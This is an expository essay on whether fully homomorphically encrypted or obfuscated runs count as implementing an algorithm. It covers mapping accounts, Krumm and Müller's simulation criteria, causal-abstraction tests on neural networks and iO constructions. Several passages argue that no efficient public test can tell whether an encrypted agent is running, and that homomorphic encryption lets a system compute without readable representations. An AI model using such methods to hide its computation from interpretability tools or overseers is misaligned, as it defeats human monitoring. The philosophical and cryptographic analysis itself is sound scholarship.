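The evaluator matches a circuit exactly, but it matches a program with branches less directly. At each branch, the encrypted run computes both results and selects one with an encrypted bit b. We can still map the run to the plain program's states by decrypting b, reading the result it selects and ignoring the other. Geiger and colleagues allow a mapping to ignore parts of the physical system. But the ignored part is also a computation, and the results of its encrypted steps also decrypt to the results of the corresponding plain steps. The mapping account therefore gives no reason to consider the encrypted chess program's extra analysis less real than the analysis the plain program would do.

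In a packed scheme such as CKKS, one ciphertext can hold 16,384 numbers, and none of them has its own place in it, because recovering any one of them requires the whole ciphertext. Chalmers's demand for distinct regions, read literally, excludes such a machine. But Geiger and colleagues permit a "translation", a reversible change of variables, before matching the parts of the physical system to the parts of the algorithm. Decryption fits this description because it turns the pair of polynomials (c₀, c₁) into the pair (c₀ + c₁s, c₁), and anyone who knows the secret key s can reverse the step. The first polynomial in the new pair is the message plus a small error, and unpacking it gives the separate numbers.

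Someone without the key can still change one packed number without changing the others. They multiply the ciphertext by a list with 0 in that number's position and 1 everywhere else, then add an encryption of the new number in that position with zeros elsewhere. The intervention acts on the whole ciphertext but affects only one part of the algorithm's state. Whether such a machine passes therefore depends on whether the algorithm's parts must occupy separate regions or only be separately controllable. Chalmers's example of virtual memory supports the second reading, because a variable that moves around a computer's memory has no fixed region either.

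### Can another key read a different run?

*Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (2024) uses the term "interpretational ambiguity" for cases in which several computations describe the same physical system. Encryption can produce an extreme case. In the one-time pad, the sender XORs the message with a random key of the same length. If the ciphertext is 01, the four possible keys 00, 01, 10 and 11 give the messages 01, 00, 11 and 10. The ciphertext gives no evidence for one message over another, so even someone with unlimited time could not work out from it which was sent.

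A single FHE ciphertext can be ambiguous too. The number 7012 encrypts 1 under the key 1001, since it equals 7 × 1001 + 5, and encrypts 0 under the key 701, since it equals 10 × 701 + 2. This ambiguity extends to the encrypted counter's run.

| Step | High ciphertext | Low ciphertext | State with key 1001 | State with key 701 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9015 | 7012 | 01 | 10 |
| 1 | 16027 | 7013 | 10 | 11 |
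| 2 | 23040 | 7014 | 11 | 00 |
| 3 | 30054 | 7015 | 00 | 01 |

Both columns are correct counts, from different starting points. The second stays correct for 12 steps, until the remainder in the high ciphertext passes 701. If we look only at this run, two short, fast mappings fit it.

The interchange intervention above rules out the key 701 but not the key 1001. When we replace 7013 with 12019 after one step, the state decodes to 10 under the key 701, so the next state should be 11. But the evaluator's next two numbers, 28046 and 12020, leave remainders of 6 and 103 when divided by 701, which decode to 01.

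The public key fixes which plaintexts an encrypted run works on, even though nobody can feasibly work them out from that key. Suppose the owner has published 12018 as an encryption of 0. Dividing it by 701 leaves 101, which is odd, so 701 cannot be the secret key. The general argument assumes perfect correctness, meaning that decryption never makes a mistake. If a public key could turn both 0 and 1 into the same ciphertext, decryption would return a single bit and be wrong in one of the two cases. So every ciphertext made with a given public key has exactly one plaintext, and any two secret keys that fit that public key decrypt it to that plaintext. Many practical schemes allow a very small chance of error, and exceptions are then correspondingly rare.

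### Two runs in one machine

*Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (Wegloop and Vach) bases a philosophical argument on a scheme without this protection. The scheme encrypts a bit x as c = x + pq, with no noise. Four numbers are enough to cover every combination of the bit decrypted with key 3 and the bit decrypted with key 5.

| Ciphertext | Bit with key 3 | Bit with key 5 |
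|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

A list of such numbers encodes two messages at once. Wegloop and Vach encode two nine-bit inputs in one list, run a small circuit on it and get −1,223,600,000. This number decrypts to 1 with the key 3 and to 0 with the key 5, the correct outputs for the two inputs.

Suppose the circuit is a program that behaves exactly like a particular person. One input is a video of somebody asking the person's name, and the other is a video of a cat playing with yarn. Wegloop and Vach assume, for the sake of argument, that a program that behaves like a person has the same experiences as that person. Encrypting the first video, running the program and decrypting with the first key then simulates the person hearing the question. Doing the same with the second video and key simulates the person watching the cat. But the list of numbers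 and the run are the same in both cases. If experience depends only on the run, one experience would have to be identical to two different ones. Wegloop and Vach conclude that the assumption is false.

The arithmetic suggests a simpler description, in which the machine stores two bits per cell and performs two computations side by side. Adding or multiplying whole numbers adds or multiplies their remainders on division by 3 and, separately, their remainders on division by 5. The machine could keep only each number's remainder on division by 15 without affecting either decryption. Each memory cell would then hold a number from 0 to 14, which corresponds to exactly one pair of remainders. We can also change one computation without changing the other. For example, adding 10 to a ciphertext of 6 gives 16, which changes the first bit from 0 to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Because there are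 two runs, there can be two experiences without contradiction.

Wegloop and Vach consider a reply of this kind, on which a computation produces every experience that it "can be interpreted to simulate". They object that a shaking box of sand would then produce experiences of all kinds, since with enough grains, some selection of their positions will match the program's input at the start and its output a little later. But like Putnam's table, that selection is fitted to one input and its output, and gives no reason to expect the right output for another input. Taking remainders on division by 3 and by 5 is a rule fixed in advance, and it works for every input. We can therefore accept that their machine carries out two runs without accepting that the sand carries out any.

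Their construction also depends on leaving out the noise. Bootstrapping uses encrypted bits of one particular key and preserves only the bit that this key decrypts, so the second message would be lost the first time the noise is reset.

### Every computation at once

In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, Stoica (2023) makes the broader claim that an ordinary computer runs its program on every possible input at once. He proves that if a machine has a clock and keeps its input in memory, its final state for one input can be reinterpreted as its final state for any other. Such a machine never reaches the same state from different inputs, so a mapping can swap the whole history of one run for that of another. This mapping satisfies the counterfactual conditions that exclude Putnam's rock, because it sends every possible run to another possible run.

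His demonstration involves two friends who want to divide six coins equally: three of 5 cents, two of 10 and one of 25. The program tests one division, in which one friend gets everything, and finds a difference of 60 cents. Stoica then applies a mapping to the result and obtains the correct answer for any other division. If U stands for running the program and S for changing the input, the mapping is

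R = U S U⁻¹.

From right to left, this undoes the run, changes the input and runs the program again. Stoica anticipates this objection and replies that his software applies R in one step, without going back to the start. But R contains the values of the coins. To find what would happen if the second friend got 5 and 25 cents, R computes 60 − 2 × (5 + 25) = 0. So R does the adding that the program was supposed to do, and the original run contributes almost nothing.

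Stoica cites fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) as an example of a computation that stays the same in encrypted form, but the comparison counts against his argument. Cryptographers require an FHE scheme to be compact, which Newman defines as meaning that the complexity of decryption does not depend on the function evaluated. The decryption map is compact in this sense, but R grows with the program it contains. Stoica himself describes the key for a server running an AI system as very large and very difficult to compute.

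Some of his examples do show real ambiguity. A device with two switches and a pointer can count as any of eight logic gates, depending on which position of each part we call 0. Similarly, if we read odd remainders as 0 and even ones as 1, every AND gate in the encrypted run becomes an OR gate. We can relabel the states of any digital computer this way, so the ambiguity gives no special reason to doubt that the encrypted run carries out the algorithm.

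### Perfect secrecy

Several theorems show that FHE cannot practically be combined with the ambiguity of the one-time pad, which would make an encrypted run fit every input equally well. Yu, Pérez-Delgado and Fitzsimons (2014) prove in *Limitations on information theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption* that if the ciphertext carries no information about the data, the data must be recoverable entirely from what the key holder kept, even when the scheme uses quantum devices. The evaluator's reply can then serve only as a description of the function, and the key holder does the computing. To describe an arbitrary reversible function of n bits, the reply needs at least 2ⁿ quantum bits, which is over a trillion for n = 40.

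Efficient FHE cannot hide data from an observer with unlimited computing power, even if a small leak is allowed. Lai and Chung (2017) prove this in *On Statistically-Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* using a database lookup. Bob wants one entry from Alice's database without revealing which. With FHE, he could encrypt the entry's number, have Alice look it up under encryption, and decrypt her reply. If the database has 100 million one-bit entries and each encrypted bit takes up 1,000 bits, they would exchange about 28,000 bits. But an earlier theorem shows that they must exchange at least 80 million bits if Alice is to learn almost nothing about Bob's choice, even with unlimited computing power. Lai and Chung's result covers ordinary circuits as well as quantum ones. The information that remains in the ciphertexts and keys allows a short decryption map to exist.

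### A computation split between two devices

A counter can be split between two devices so that only their combined state determines the counter's state. For each bit of the counter's state, devices A and B each hold a random bit, and the XOR of the two is the true bit. At each step, each device replaces its high bit with the XOR of its high and low bits, and device A also flips its low bit.

| Step | Device A | Device B | XOR of the two |
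|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 01 |
| 1 | 11 | 01 | 10 |
| 2 | 00 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 01 | 01 | 00 |

The counter needs only XOR, so the devices never need to communicate. AND gates are harder because they require multiplying a bit on one device by a bit on the other. A standard technique gives the devices shared random bits in advance, which they use to mask the bits they exchange. Each device's complete record, including the messages it receives, is still random and independent of the data. The theorems concern a single evaluator, so this does not contradict them.

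For the pair of devices, the mapping is simply the XOR of the two memories. It requires no key and no assumption that certain problems are hard to solve. If we flip device A's low bit, the combined low bit flips too, and the combined count continues correctly from the new state.

Device A's record on its own is like a message encrypted with a one-time pad, because it fits all four starting states equally well, depending on what device B holds. A mapping from device A alone can reproduce the count from 01 only if it includes B's bits. For the counter, two bits are enough. In a circuit with AND gates, the devices use fresh random bits at every gate, so the number of bits the mapping must include grows with the run, as the rock's table does. Only the pair of devices, taken as one physical system, runs the algorithm on the original input. Device A does count correctly through 10, 11, 00 and 01,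 but it starts from a randomly chosen state.

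## Can a limit on the map's complexity separate real runs from sham ones?

The decryption map fits the evaluator's run, but Putnam's table also fits the rock's, so fit alone can't separate real runs from sham ones. One proposal is to count only simple mappings. Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, tried several ways of making "simple" precise, but their attempts failed on cases that included an encrypted computation.

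Krumm and Müller write about free will. In their example, a cook named John chooses among thousands of breakfasts, and on some mornings he makes an omelette with maple syrup in memory of his late Canadian wife. Overnight, a machine scans his flat, and a computer locked in a safe uses the scan to predict what he will cook. They ask whether the computer must at some point contain a counterpart of John's memory of her. If every successful prediction must involve such a counterpart, however slow the prediction is, they regard John's thoughts as the source of his choice. They call this property computational sourcehood and conjecture that many processes have it. To state the conjecture exactly, they need to define when one machine's run contains another's, which is again the problem of implementation.

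### Simulation relative to a set of simple functions

They work with Turing machines. A Turing machine has a finite table of rules and some tapes divided into cells, and a head on each tape reads or writes one cell at a time. Their machines have three tapes, for input, work and output. A configuration consists of the machine's internal state, the contents of its tapes and the positions of its heads at one moment. A universal Turing machine reads a description of any other machine T, followed by an input x, and produces the output T would give for x.

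Textbook universal machines plainly contain the run of T. Krumm and Müller describe one that keeps T's rules in one stretch of tape, a copy of T's tape in another, and T's current state in a small buffer. In each cycle, the machine looks up the rule that applies and updates the copy. Anyone who knows this layout can read off T's configuration by finding a few markers and counting symbols.

To generalise this, we choose a set S of functions that count as simple. Each takes a configuration and returns either another configuration or a sign that there is nothing to read. A machine M simulates T, relative to S, if a single function φ in S, applied to M's successive configurations, gives exactly T's trace for every input once we discard the moments with nothing to read. Krumm and Müller require S to contain the function that changes nothing, and to contain the result of applying any two of its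 members in turn. Simulation is then a preorder, meaning that every machine simulates itself, and if A simulates B and B simulates C, then A simulates C.

A table fitted to one run doesn't meet this definition, because φ has to work for every input. Which other machines meet it depends on S. If S contains only the function that changes nothing, a machine simulates only machines that match it in every configuration. Even the textbook universal machine then fails to simulate T, because its input tape holds the description of T as well as x.

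### A clock that simulates everything

At the other extreme, S contains every computable function. Krumm and Müller prove that a clock then simulates every Turing machine. Their clock ignores its input and writes one mark on its work tape at each step. For any machine T, let φ read x from the clock's input tape, count the marks to get the time t, run T on x for t steps, and return the result. The successive results form T's trace, although the clock only counts steps. The clock counts as simulating T on every input because the input stays on the clock's tape, where φ can read it.

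Requiring φ to be fast, the obvious repair, does not rule out the clock. Krumm and Müller consider functions whose running time is at most proportional to the length of the configuration. A stricter limit would make little sense, since just reading the configuration takes that long. After t steps the clock has t marks on its tape, so φ can take about t steps. That is enough for it to move along the marks and carry out one step of T at each.

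This second proof depends on the clock keeping a tally. A clock that counted in binary would have only about 30 digits on its work tape after a billion steps, and a φ limited by the length of the configuration could not run T for a billion steps. The flaw is that φ's time limit grows with the length of the run. We could instead base the limit on the size of T's state. On a long run, the clock's φ would then exceed the limit, while the decryption map would stay within it because its running time does not grow with the length of the run. But a clock could still pass on any run short enough for φ to carry out within the limit.

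### A machine that masks its own tape

Krumm and Müller then argue that time limits also exclude runs that ought to count. They modify a textbook universal machine so that it masks its copy of T's work tape. Each cell i has a masking bit aᵢ, the answer to a yes-or-no problem that takes exponential time to solve. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that such problems exist. The modified machine does the following for every step of T:

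1. It reads the cell under T's head, which is unmasked, and looks up what T would write there and which way T would move.
2. It computes the masking bits of this cell and of the next one.
3. It masks the new symbol by XORing it with the first bit, and unmasks the next cell with the second.
4. It erases its working.

Suppose the first four masking bits are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and T's head is on the third cell. T writes a 0 there and moves right. Square brackets mark the cell under the head.

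| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| T's tape before the step | 1 | 0 | [1] | 1 |
| Stored copy before the step | 0 | 1 | [1] | 0 |
| T's tape after the step | 1 | 0 | 0 | [1] |
| Stored copy after the step | 0 | 1 | 0 | [1] |

The machine gives the same outputs as the textbook one and goes through T's steps one by one, but at most two cells of the copy are unmasked at any moment. To read T's configuration, φ would have to compute the masking bits of all the other cells, and a function that does this should not count as simple.

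The argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that φ only reads what the machine has already simulated. At least for some input and for many steps t, it extracts T's state at step t after the machine has finished simulating that step and before it has finished the next. This excludes a φ that runs T by itself, as in the case of the clock. The second is that the machine's scratch work doesn't really help unmask other cells. The third is that T writes many bits and that there is no shortcut to them. If T were itself a clock, for instance, φ could count the nonblank cells and put a mark in each. Krumm and Müller suggest a machine that counts in binary for a very long time as an example without a shortcut. Their argument is informal because a full proof would be very cumbersome, and their conclusion holds only if the argument can be made rigorous.

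Time limits therefore wrongly admit the clock and exclude the masked machine. The second error is less serious for physical machines than for ideal ones. An ideal tape has no end, so φ would need infinitely many masking bits. A real machine has a fixed amount of memory. If it has 1,000 cells, we can write the 1,000 masking bits into φ, which then reads any configuration quickly, for every input and however long the run lasts. The masked machine is also hard to read only from an isolated snapshot. It exposes each symbol as it handles it, so someone who records the run from the beginning sees everything that T writes and can reconstruct the whole tape without computing any masking bits.

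Unlike the masked machine, an FHE evaluator never unmasks anything, so a complete record of its run is as unreadable as a snapshot. But FHE has a key, which the masked machine lacks. If φ is the decryption map with the key written in, and M's input is an encryption of T's, the evaluator simulates T even under a strict time limit on φ.

Krumm and Müller also require that an algorithm be able to work out φ from the description of T, so that people can know how to read the simulation. The corresponding requirement for FHE is that an algorithm can work out φ from the public key. Exhaustive search would do it, but would take far too long to be useful. Whether the evaluator satisfies a limit on complexity therefore depends on whether the limit applies only to using the mapping or also to finding it.

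### Mappings that preserve structure

Krumm and Müller's own response is to let φ be arbitrarily hard to compute. They propose instead that it should preserve structure, so that similar configurations of T correspond to similar configurations of the simulating machine. More exactly, if φ maps a configuration m of the machine to a configuration c of T, then for each configuration close to c, there must be a configuration close to m that φ maps to it.

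The clock fails this condition badly. Suppose a universal machine T prints 2^100 bits on some 10-bit input and then stops. Flipping any one of these output bits gives a close neighbour of T's final configuration, so there are 2^100 such neighbours. A clock configuration consists only of an input and a time. Let the distance between two of them be the number of changed input bits plus the changes in input length and time. Then fewer than 2^(10+3k) clock configurations lie within distance k of the one corresponding to T's final configuration. For k = 30, that is fewer than 2^100, too few to cover all the neighbours, so some single-bit change in T corresponds to a change of more than 30 in the clock. For longer inputs this distance grows faster than any computable function, because the maximum length of a universal machine's output on n-bit inputs does too.

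The masked machine passes, because flipping one bit of T's tape requires flipping one bit of the masked copy. The encrypted counter also generally passes. Its ciphertexts 7012 and 7013 differ in only one binary digit and encrypt opposite bits.

A packed scheme is harder to judge. We can change one of the 16,384 numbers in a CKKS ciphertext by adding an encoding of the difference to the polynomial c₀ and leaving c₁ unchanged. This may change all 32,768 of c₀'s coefficients, but each by an amount that is tiny compared with the modulus. The two ciphertexts are far apart if we count the digits that changed, but close if we measure the size of the changes. Krumm and Müller do not settle what "close" means. They suspect that counting digits is the wrong measure, and that the right one may depend on what the machine does with its states.

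The condition is also too weak on its own. Suppose we give the clock an unused spare tape full of zeros. Let φ compute T's configuration in bits, as before, and then flip each bit for which the spare tape holds a 1. We can now reach every neighbour of T's configuration by changing one symbol on the spare tape, so the mapping preserves structure perfectly. But if we write a 1 on that tape, φ flips the same bit at every later step, whereas in T a changed bit would normally affect others. A structure-preserving mapping therefore still has to pass the test of interventions, as the decryption map does.

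### What an efficient test can detect

None of these criteria establishes whether anyone can check that a run meets it. For encrypted runs, semantic security by definition limits what a checker can do.

Suppose the owner encrypts an agent, meaning its program together with its memories, as a string of L bits. The evaluator runs the ciphertexts through a universal circuit, which carries out whatever program it receives. In a second run, the owner encrypts L zeros instead, and the evaluator uses the same circuit for the same number of steps. We can set up the circuit so that a string of zeros stands for a program that does nothing. Now take any efficient test that examines the public key, the evaluation key and the complete record of a run, and answers yes or no to the question of whether this agent is running. Then

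|P(yes, given the agent) − P(yes, given the zeros)|

is too small to be noticeable, in the sense used in the definition of semantic security.

The reason is the same one that makes any record of a run unreadable, which is that a test that distinguished the runs would also distinguish the input ciphertexts. The definition concerns a single encrypted bit, but the agent's string has L bits, so the argument has to be extended. Suppose a test accepted 90 per cent of the agent runs and 10 per cent of the zero runs. We can turn the agent's string into zeros by changing one bit at a time, in at most L steps. The differences at each step add up to 80 percentage points, so at least one step contributes 80/L points or more. The attacker can encrypt all the other bits with the public key and use the test to guess the bit changed at that step. For an agent of a million bits, the advantage may be less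 than one in a million, but it is still too large for a semantically secure scheme, since L is at most a polynomial in the security parameter.

If the owner has encrypted the program as well as the data, any criterion that distinguishes the encrypted agent from the encrypted zeros therefore cannot be tested efficiently using only public information. One response is to accept this limit. The criterion "a short, fast mapping exists" still classifies the two runs differently, because decryption reveals the agent's states in one and an idle program in the other. Anyone with the key can check this quickly, but nobody without it can feasibly do so. Similarly, the product of two large primes has exactly one pair of prime factors, whether or not anyone can find them. Millhouse's criterion is already harder to apply, since no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for an arbitrary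 mapping. The limit is a minor drawback if a criterion only has to state what implementation is, but a more serious one if an agent has to apply the criterion to find itself in the world.

Another response is to let the verdict depend on something outside the public record, such as the secret key or the history of how the ciphertexts were prepared. Semantic security does not limit a test that can use these. But if the key only helps us find out whether the agent is running, this response is the same as the first. It is a separate position only if the key or the history helps make it true that the agent is running. In that case, destroying a key in another city might stop the agent without changing anything in the machine.

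The remaining response is to treat both runs the same way. If both count as running the agent, then so does an encrypted run of any other program of the same length. This is a new version of the triviality argument, in which every encrypted universal circuit runs every program that fits into it. If neither counts, the evaluator produces the agent's decisions in encrypted form although the agent has not run anywhere. The second option is less absurd, but it ignores that the owner can decrypt any intermediate state and find the agent's state there, and can change that state and get the predicted results.

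### The same problem in neural networks

Researchers who look for algorithms inside neural networks also have to decide which mappings to allow. They use a theory of interventions called causal abstraction. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues matches any network to any algorithm when the mapping has no limit. It assumes that there are at most countably many possible inputs, and that the network gives the right answers and is large enough for the algorithm to fit into it. It also assumes that every layer of the network keeps all the information about the input and has some state leading to each possible output.

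The second assumption makes the network comparable to Krumm and Müller's clock. If a layer's state identifies the input, a mapping can recover the input from it and compute whatever the algorithm would have computed by that stage. The third assumption lets the mapping translate each intervention into a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires.

The experiments tested whether such mappings can be found in practice. One used a small three-layer network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. A plausible algorithm for this first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of mapping. The simplest assigned each of the algorithm's variables to a group of individual neurons. The second rotated the layer's activity space, a linear operation, before making this assignment. The third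 passed the activity through a reversible neural network, which can represent much more complicated relations. They trained the linear and non-linear mappings so that interventions on the network would have the effects the algorithm predicts, then measured how often they did on new cases.

With rotations, success fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the algorithm's variables are easy to find early in the network and hard to find later. With the non-linear mappings, success was close to perfect in every layer. These mappings also succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on untrained networks with random weights.

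The language models were Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this. The largest began to succeed after about 3,000 training steps, but a non-linear mapping with eight layers fitted it almost perfectly throughout training, and even before the first step. The success of linear mappings followed the model's own performance much more closely.

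For one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and computes the answer directly from there, none of the three kinds of mapping did better than about 50 per cent, the rate of guessing. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear mapping was too small. Geiger and colleagues mention the difficulty of learning such mappings as a sign of how contrived they are, but this fits this algorithm's result better than the others.

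The algorithms in these experiments have only a few steps. The algorithm for the sentence task has a single intermediate variable, which records which of the two names is repeated. A mapping with eight layers is easily large enough to compute that itself. A fixed time limit has the same weakness, since a clock can satisfy it if the run is short. The decryption map, however, is far too small to do the work of a long program. Sutter and colleagues found another sign of sham mappings that does not depend on the length of the run. When they tested a mapping on sentences with names that were not in its training data, it mostly failed.

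Geiger and colleagues defend their permissive definition by arguing that even a contrived mapping gives an experimenter complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms, and that the interventions are modular, so the experimenter can change one variable and leave the rest alone. If causal explanation is knowledge of what would happen under interventions, such a mapping provides everything a causal explanation requires. To exclude contrived mappings, we would need another criterion, such as how natural the parts are or what they represent.

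Geiger and colleagues ask more of a good explanation because we see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, want to predict what it will do after further learning, and usually have only a vague idea of what its task includes. For example, if a child who can compare shapes and faces has learned the general algorithm for comparing pairs, we can predict that the child will also be able to compare arrows. They expect the right limits on mappings to depend on the task and on whether the system is a brain or an artificial network.

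Researchers most often limit the map to linear mappings, which would exclude the decryption map because it takes remainders. But according to *Parasite Features* (2026), linear mappings can also pick out a false variable by linking features that have no causal connection with each other. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Linear limits are therefore both too strict and too loose, as are Krumm and Müller's time limits. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends partial safeguards, such as giving each variable its own separate parts of the system and intervening on several variables at once. A bitwise FHE scheme would pass both, since each bit has its own ciphertext and an experimenter can replace any number of ciphertexts at once.

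Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, use homomorphic encryption to make a point about a common method in neuroscience, comparing patterns of activity to find out what a brain or a network computes. They trained a network to report two features of its input, one easy and linear, the other hard and highly non-linear. It learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variation in the layer just before the output, and the hard one for only about 5 per cent. When they compared networks' patterns of activity, a network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task. Networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy ones.

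Homomorphic encryption is Lampinen and colleagues' extreme case, because it shows that a system can compute systematically without holding its information in any form the usual methods would detect. They do not suggest that brains or trained networks encrypt themselves. They note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and that the need for efficiency may help keep learned systems readable.

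They advise researchers to describe a system's behaviour as completely as possible and then look for the cause of each part. This would work for their network with the hard feature, because the network's output openly includes that feature, but not for an evaluator running a hidden program, whose outputs are encrypted too.

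## Which algorithm does an obfuscated program run?

An obfuscated program takes ordinary inputs and gives readable outputs, whereas an FHE evaluator's outputs are unreadable until someone decrypts them. In *Obfuscation*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) says the difference is that obfuscation hides the code and not the data. Anyone can run the program on as many inputs as they like and see what function it computes, but they cannot see how it gets from input to output.

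Many algorithms can compute the same function. Suppose program A adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time. For n = 5, its running total is 1, 3, 6, 10 and then 15. Program B multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result, so it computes 30 and then 15. If someone obfuscates one of these programs and gives us the obfuscated version to run, which algorithm is our machine running?

### Why no obfuscated program is a perfect black box

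Ideally, having the obfuscated program would tell us no more than being able to send it inputs and read its outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper whose first version appeared in 2001, turn this into a definition. An obfuscator O turns a program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger and slower. Let T be any efficient test that examines O(P) and answers yes or no. O is a black-box obfuscator if, for every T, there is an efficient procedure S that can only query P, never sees any code, and answers yes almost exactly as often. In symbols,

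|P(T says yes, given O(P)) − P(S says yes, querying P)|

must be too small to be noticeable.

Barak and colleagues prove that no obfuscator achieves this for every program. Their proof uses something we can do with code but not with a black box, which is to give it to another program as input. Pick two secret random strings, α and β, of 100 bits each, and write two programs:

- C returns β on the input α, and 0 on every other input.
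- D takes a program as its input and runs it on α. It returns 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who has the code of both programs, however well obfuscated, can run D on C and get 1. If we replace C with a program Z that always returns 0, D returns 0 (unless β happens to be all zeros), so anyone with the code can tell C from Z. Someone who can only query the programs can't reliably do this, because C differs from Z on only one of 2^100 inputs, and a person who lacks α and β is unlikely to write a program on which D returns 1.

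The definition concerns a single program, so the next step joins C and D into one program F with an extra input bit. F acts as C when the bit is 0 and as D when it is 1. Someone with the obfuscated F makes two copies, fixes the bit at 0 in the first and at 1 in the second, and runs the second with the first as its input.

Circuits need one more step because a circuit has a fixed number of input wires, and the obfuscated F may be too large to fit into its own input. Barak and colleagues solve this with a form of homomorphic encryption. They replace D with a circuit that contains an encryption key and gives out encryptions of the bits of α. Given two encrypted bits and a type of gate, the circuit returns an encryption of that gate's output. Given a list of encrypted bits, it returns α if they decrypt to β. An attacker can then run the obfuscated C on the encrypted α, one gate at a time, and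 submit the encrypted result.

This version assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. But an efficient black-box obfuscator for all circuits would itself provide a one-way function, so no such obfuscator can exist even without this assumption.

For some functions, obfuscation fails completely. Barak and colleagues add a third part to the program, which returns the source code of D when given the input α. Anyone with any program that computes the resulting function can then efficiently rebuild the original source code, although queries alone reveal almost nothing about it. Recovering this code does not identify the algorithm being run, because the procedure returns the same code even when applied to an equivalent program written quite differently.

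### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker standard that their proof does not rule out. An obfuscator achieves indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) if, for any two programs A and B that have equal size and compute the same function, and for any efficient test,

|P(yes, given iO(A)) − P(yes, given iO(B))|

is too small to be noticeable. This does not require iO(A) to hide anything in particular, only to reveal the same things as iO(B). It escapes the impossibility proof because C and Z compute different functions, so iO does not have to hide the difference between them.

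Even so, *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) shows that efficient iO hides as much as any method can. Suppose another method turns A into a program A*. We can pad A with idle gates until it is as large as A*, then apply iO to it. The result is indistinguishable from iO(A*). Anyone who has A* can compute iO(A*), so iO(A*) reveals nothing that A* does not. The obfuscation of the padded A therefore reveals no more than A* does.

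### What the machine's memory contains

In 2013, Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first plausible way to build iO for general programs. Their design uses FHE and works in three steps.

1. The obfuscator encrypts A's source code twice, under two different FHE keys, and publishes both ciphertexts.
2. The user chooses an input x and runs a universal circuit on each ciphertext. This gives two encryptions of A(x).
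3. The user gives both results, with a proof that the evaluation was correct, to a small program that the obfuscator has also published. This program contains the first secret key. If the proof is valid, it decrypts the first result and prints A(x).

The small program also has to be obfuscated, or anyone could read the key in it. It is simple enough for a weaker obfuscator that handles only shallow circuits, which have few layers of gates. So during the long middle step, the machine's memory looks like that of an FHE evaluator running a hidden program, except that x is unencrypted.

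More recent constructions use other components but keep this general plan. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, explains that both the traditional constructions and a newer one, diamond iO, run the computation under FHE inside a second layer of encryption, which allows decryption only of a correctly computed result. In diamond iO, the second layer attaches a list of numbers to every wire of the circuit that carries out the FHE evaluation:

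s(B − mG) + e.

Here m is the bit on the wire, s is a secret, B is a public matrix belonging to that wire, G is a fixed public matrix, and e is a small error. Without s, these numbers look random because learning with errors (LWE) is hard. The user can see m, but m is only one bit of an FHE ciphertext. The user can compute the numbers for a gate's output wire from the numbers on its input wires. If every step was correct, the user can recover the answer with the numbers on the last wires.

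The difficult part was finding a secure version of these components. According to Jain, Lin and Sahai, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, every construction before theirs relied on assumptions that cryptographers had made up for the purpose, and attackers broke several of them. Their 2021 theorem instead derives iO from four assumptions that researchers had already studied for other reasons:

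- LWE is hard.
- A variant called learning parity with noise is hard. In this variant, most of the equations are exactly right and a few are completely wrong.
- There is a pseudorandom generator (a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random) in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits.
- A certain problem is hard in bilinear groups, which are mathematical structures that let us multiply hidden numbers together, but only once.

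Jain and colleagues needed a pseudorandom generator that multiplies secret numbers at most two at a time, whereas the generators in the third assumption generally need longer products. They publish the seed only in encrypted form, using learning parity with noise, which adds a few errors to it. The generator's calculation removes the encryption but not the errors, so it runs on a slightly faulty seed that nobody sees. To keep this calculation within the two-number limit, they compute some products of the secret key's numbers in advance. Few seed bits are wrong and each output bit depends on only a few seed bits, so most of the output is right. The construction must then correct the rest without revealing where the errors are.

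Suppose 3 of 10,000 output values are wrong. We can write the corrections into a 100-by-100 table that is zero everywhere else. Such a table is always the product of a 100-by-3 table and a 3-by-100 table, which together have only 600 entries. To recover a correction, we multiply pairs of entries and add the results, so the calculation stays within the limit. The actual construction has too many errors for a single table, so Jain and colleagues distribute the outputs at random among many small tables and compress each one.

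### How secure and how slow is it in 2026?

Later in 2021, Lin's talk abstract *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* reported a version that needs only three assumptions. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis affects the assumption about pseudorandom generators most directly, because recovering a seed from its output is a constraint problem much like 3-SAT. But the theorem only needs the problems behind these assumptions to resist attacks of roughly 2^(n^c) steps, for some constant c above zero that can be very small. An attack that divides the exponent by √(log n) still takes far more steps than that. Cryptographers are nonetheless uneasy about what AI may find next, as The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported in October 2026.

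Quantum computers are a clearer threat because a known quantum algorithm efficiently solves the problem in bilinear groups. Some other constructions use only lattices and may resist quantum attacks, but they rely on newer assumptions. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) cites three such candidates and a more recent one that relies partly on a new variant of LWE.

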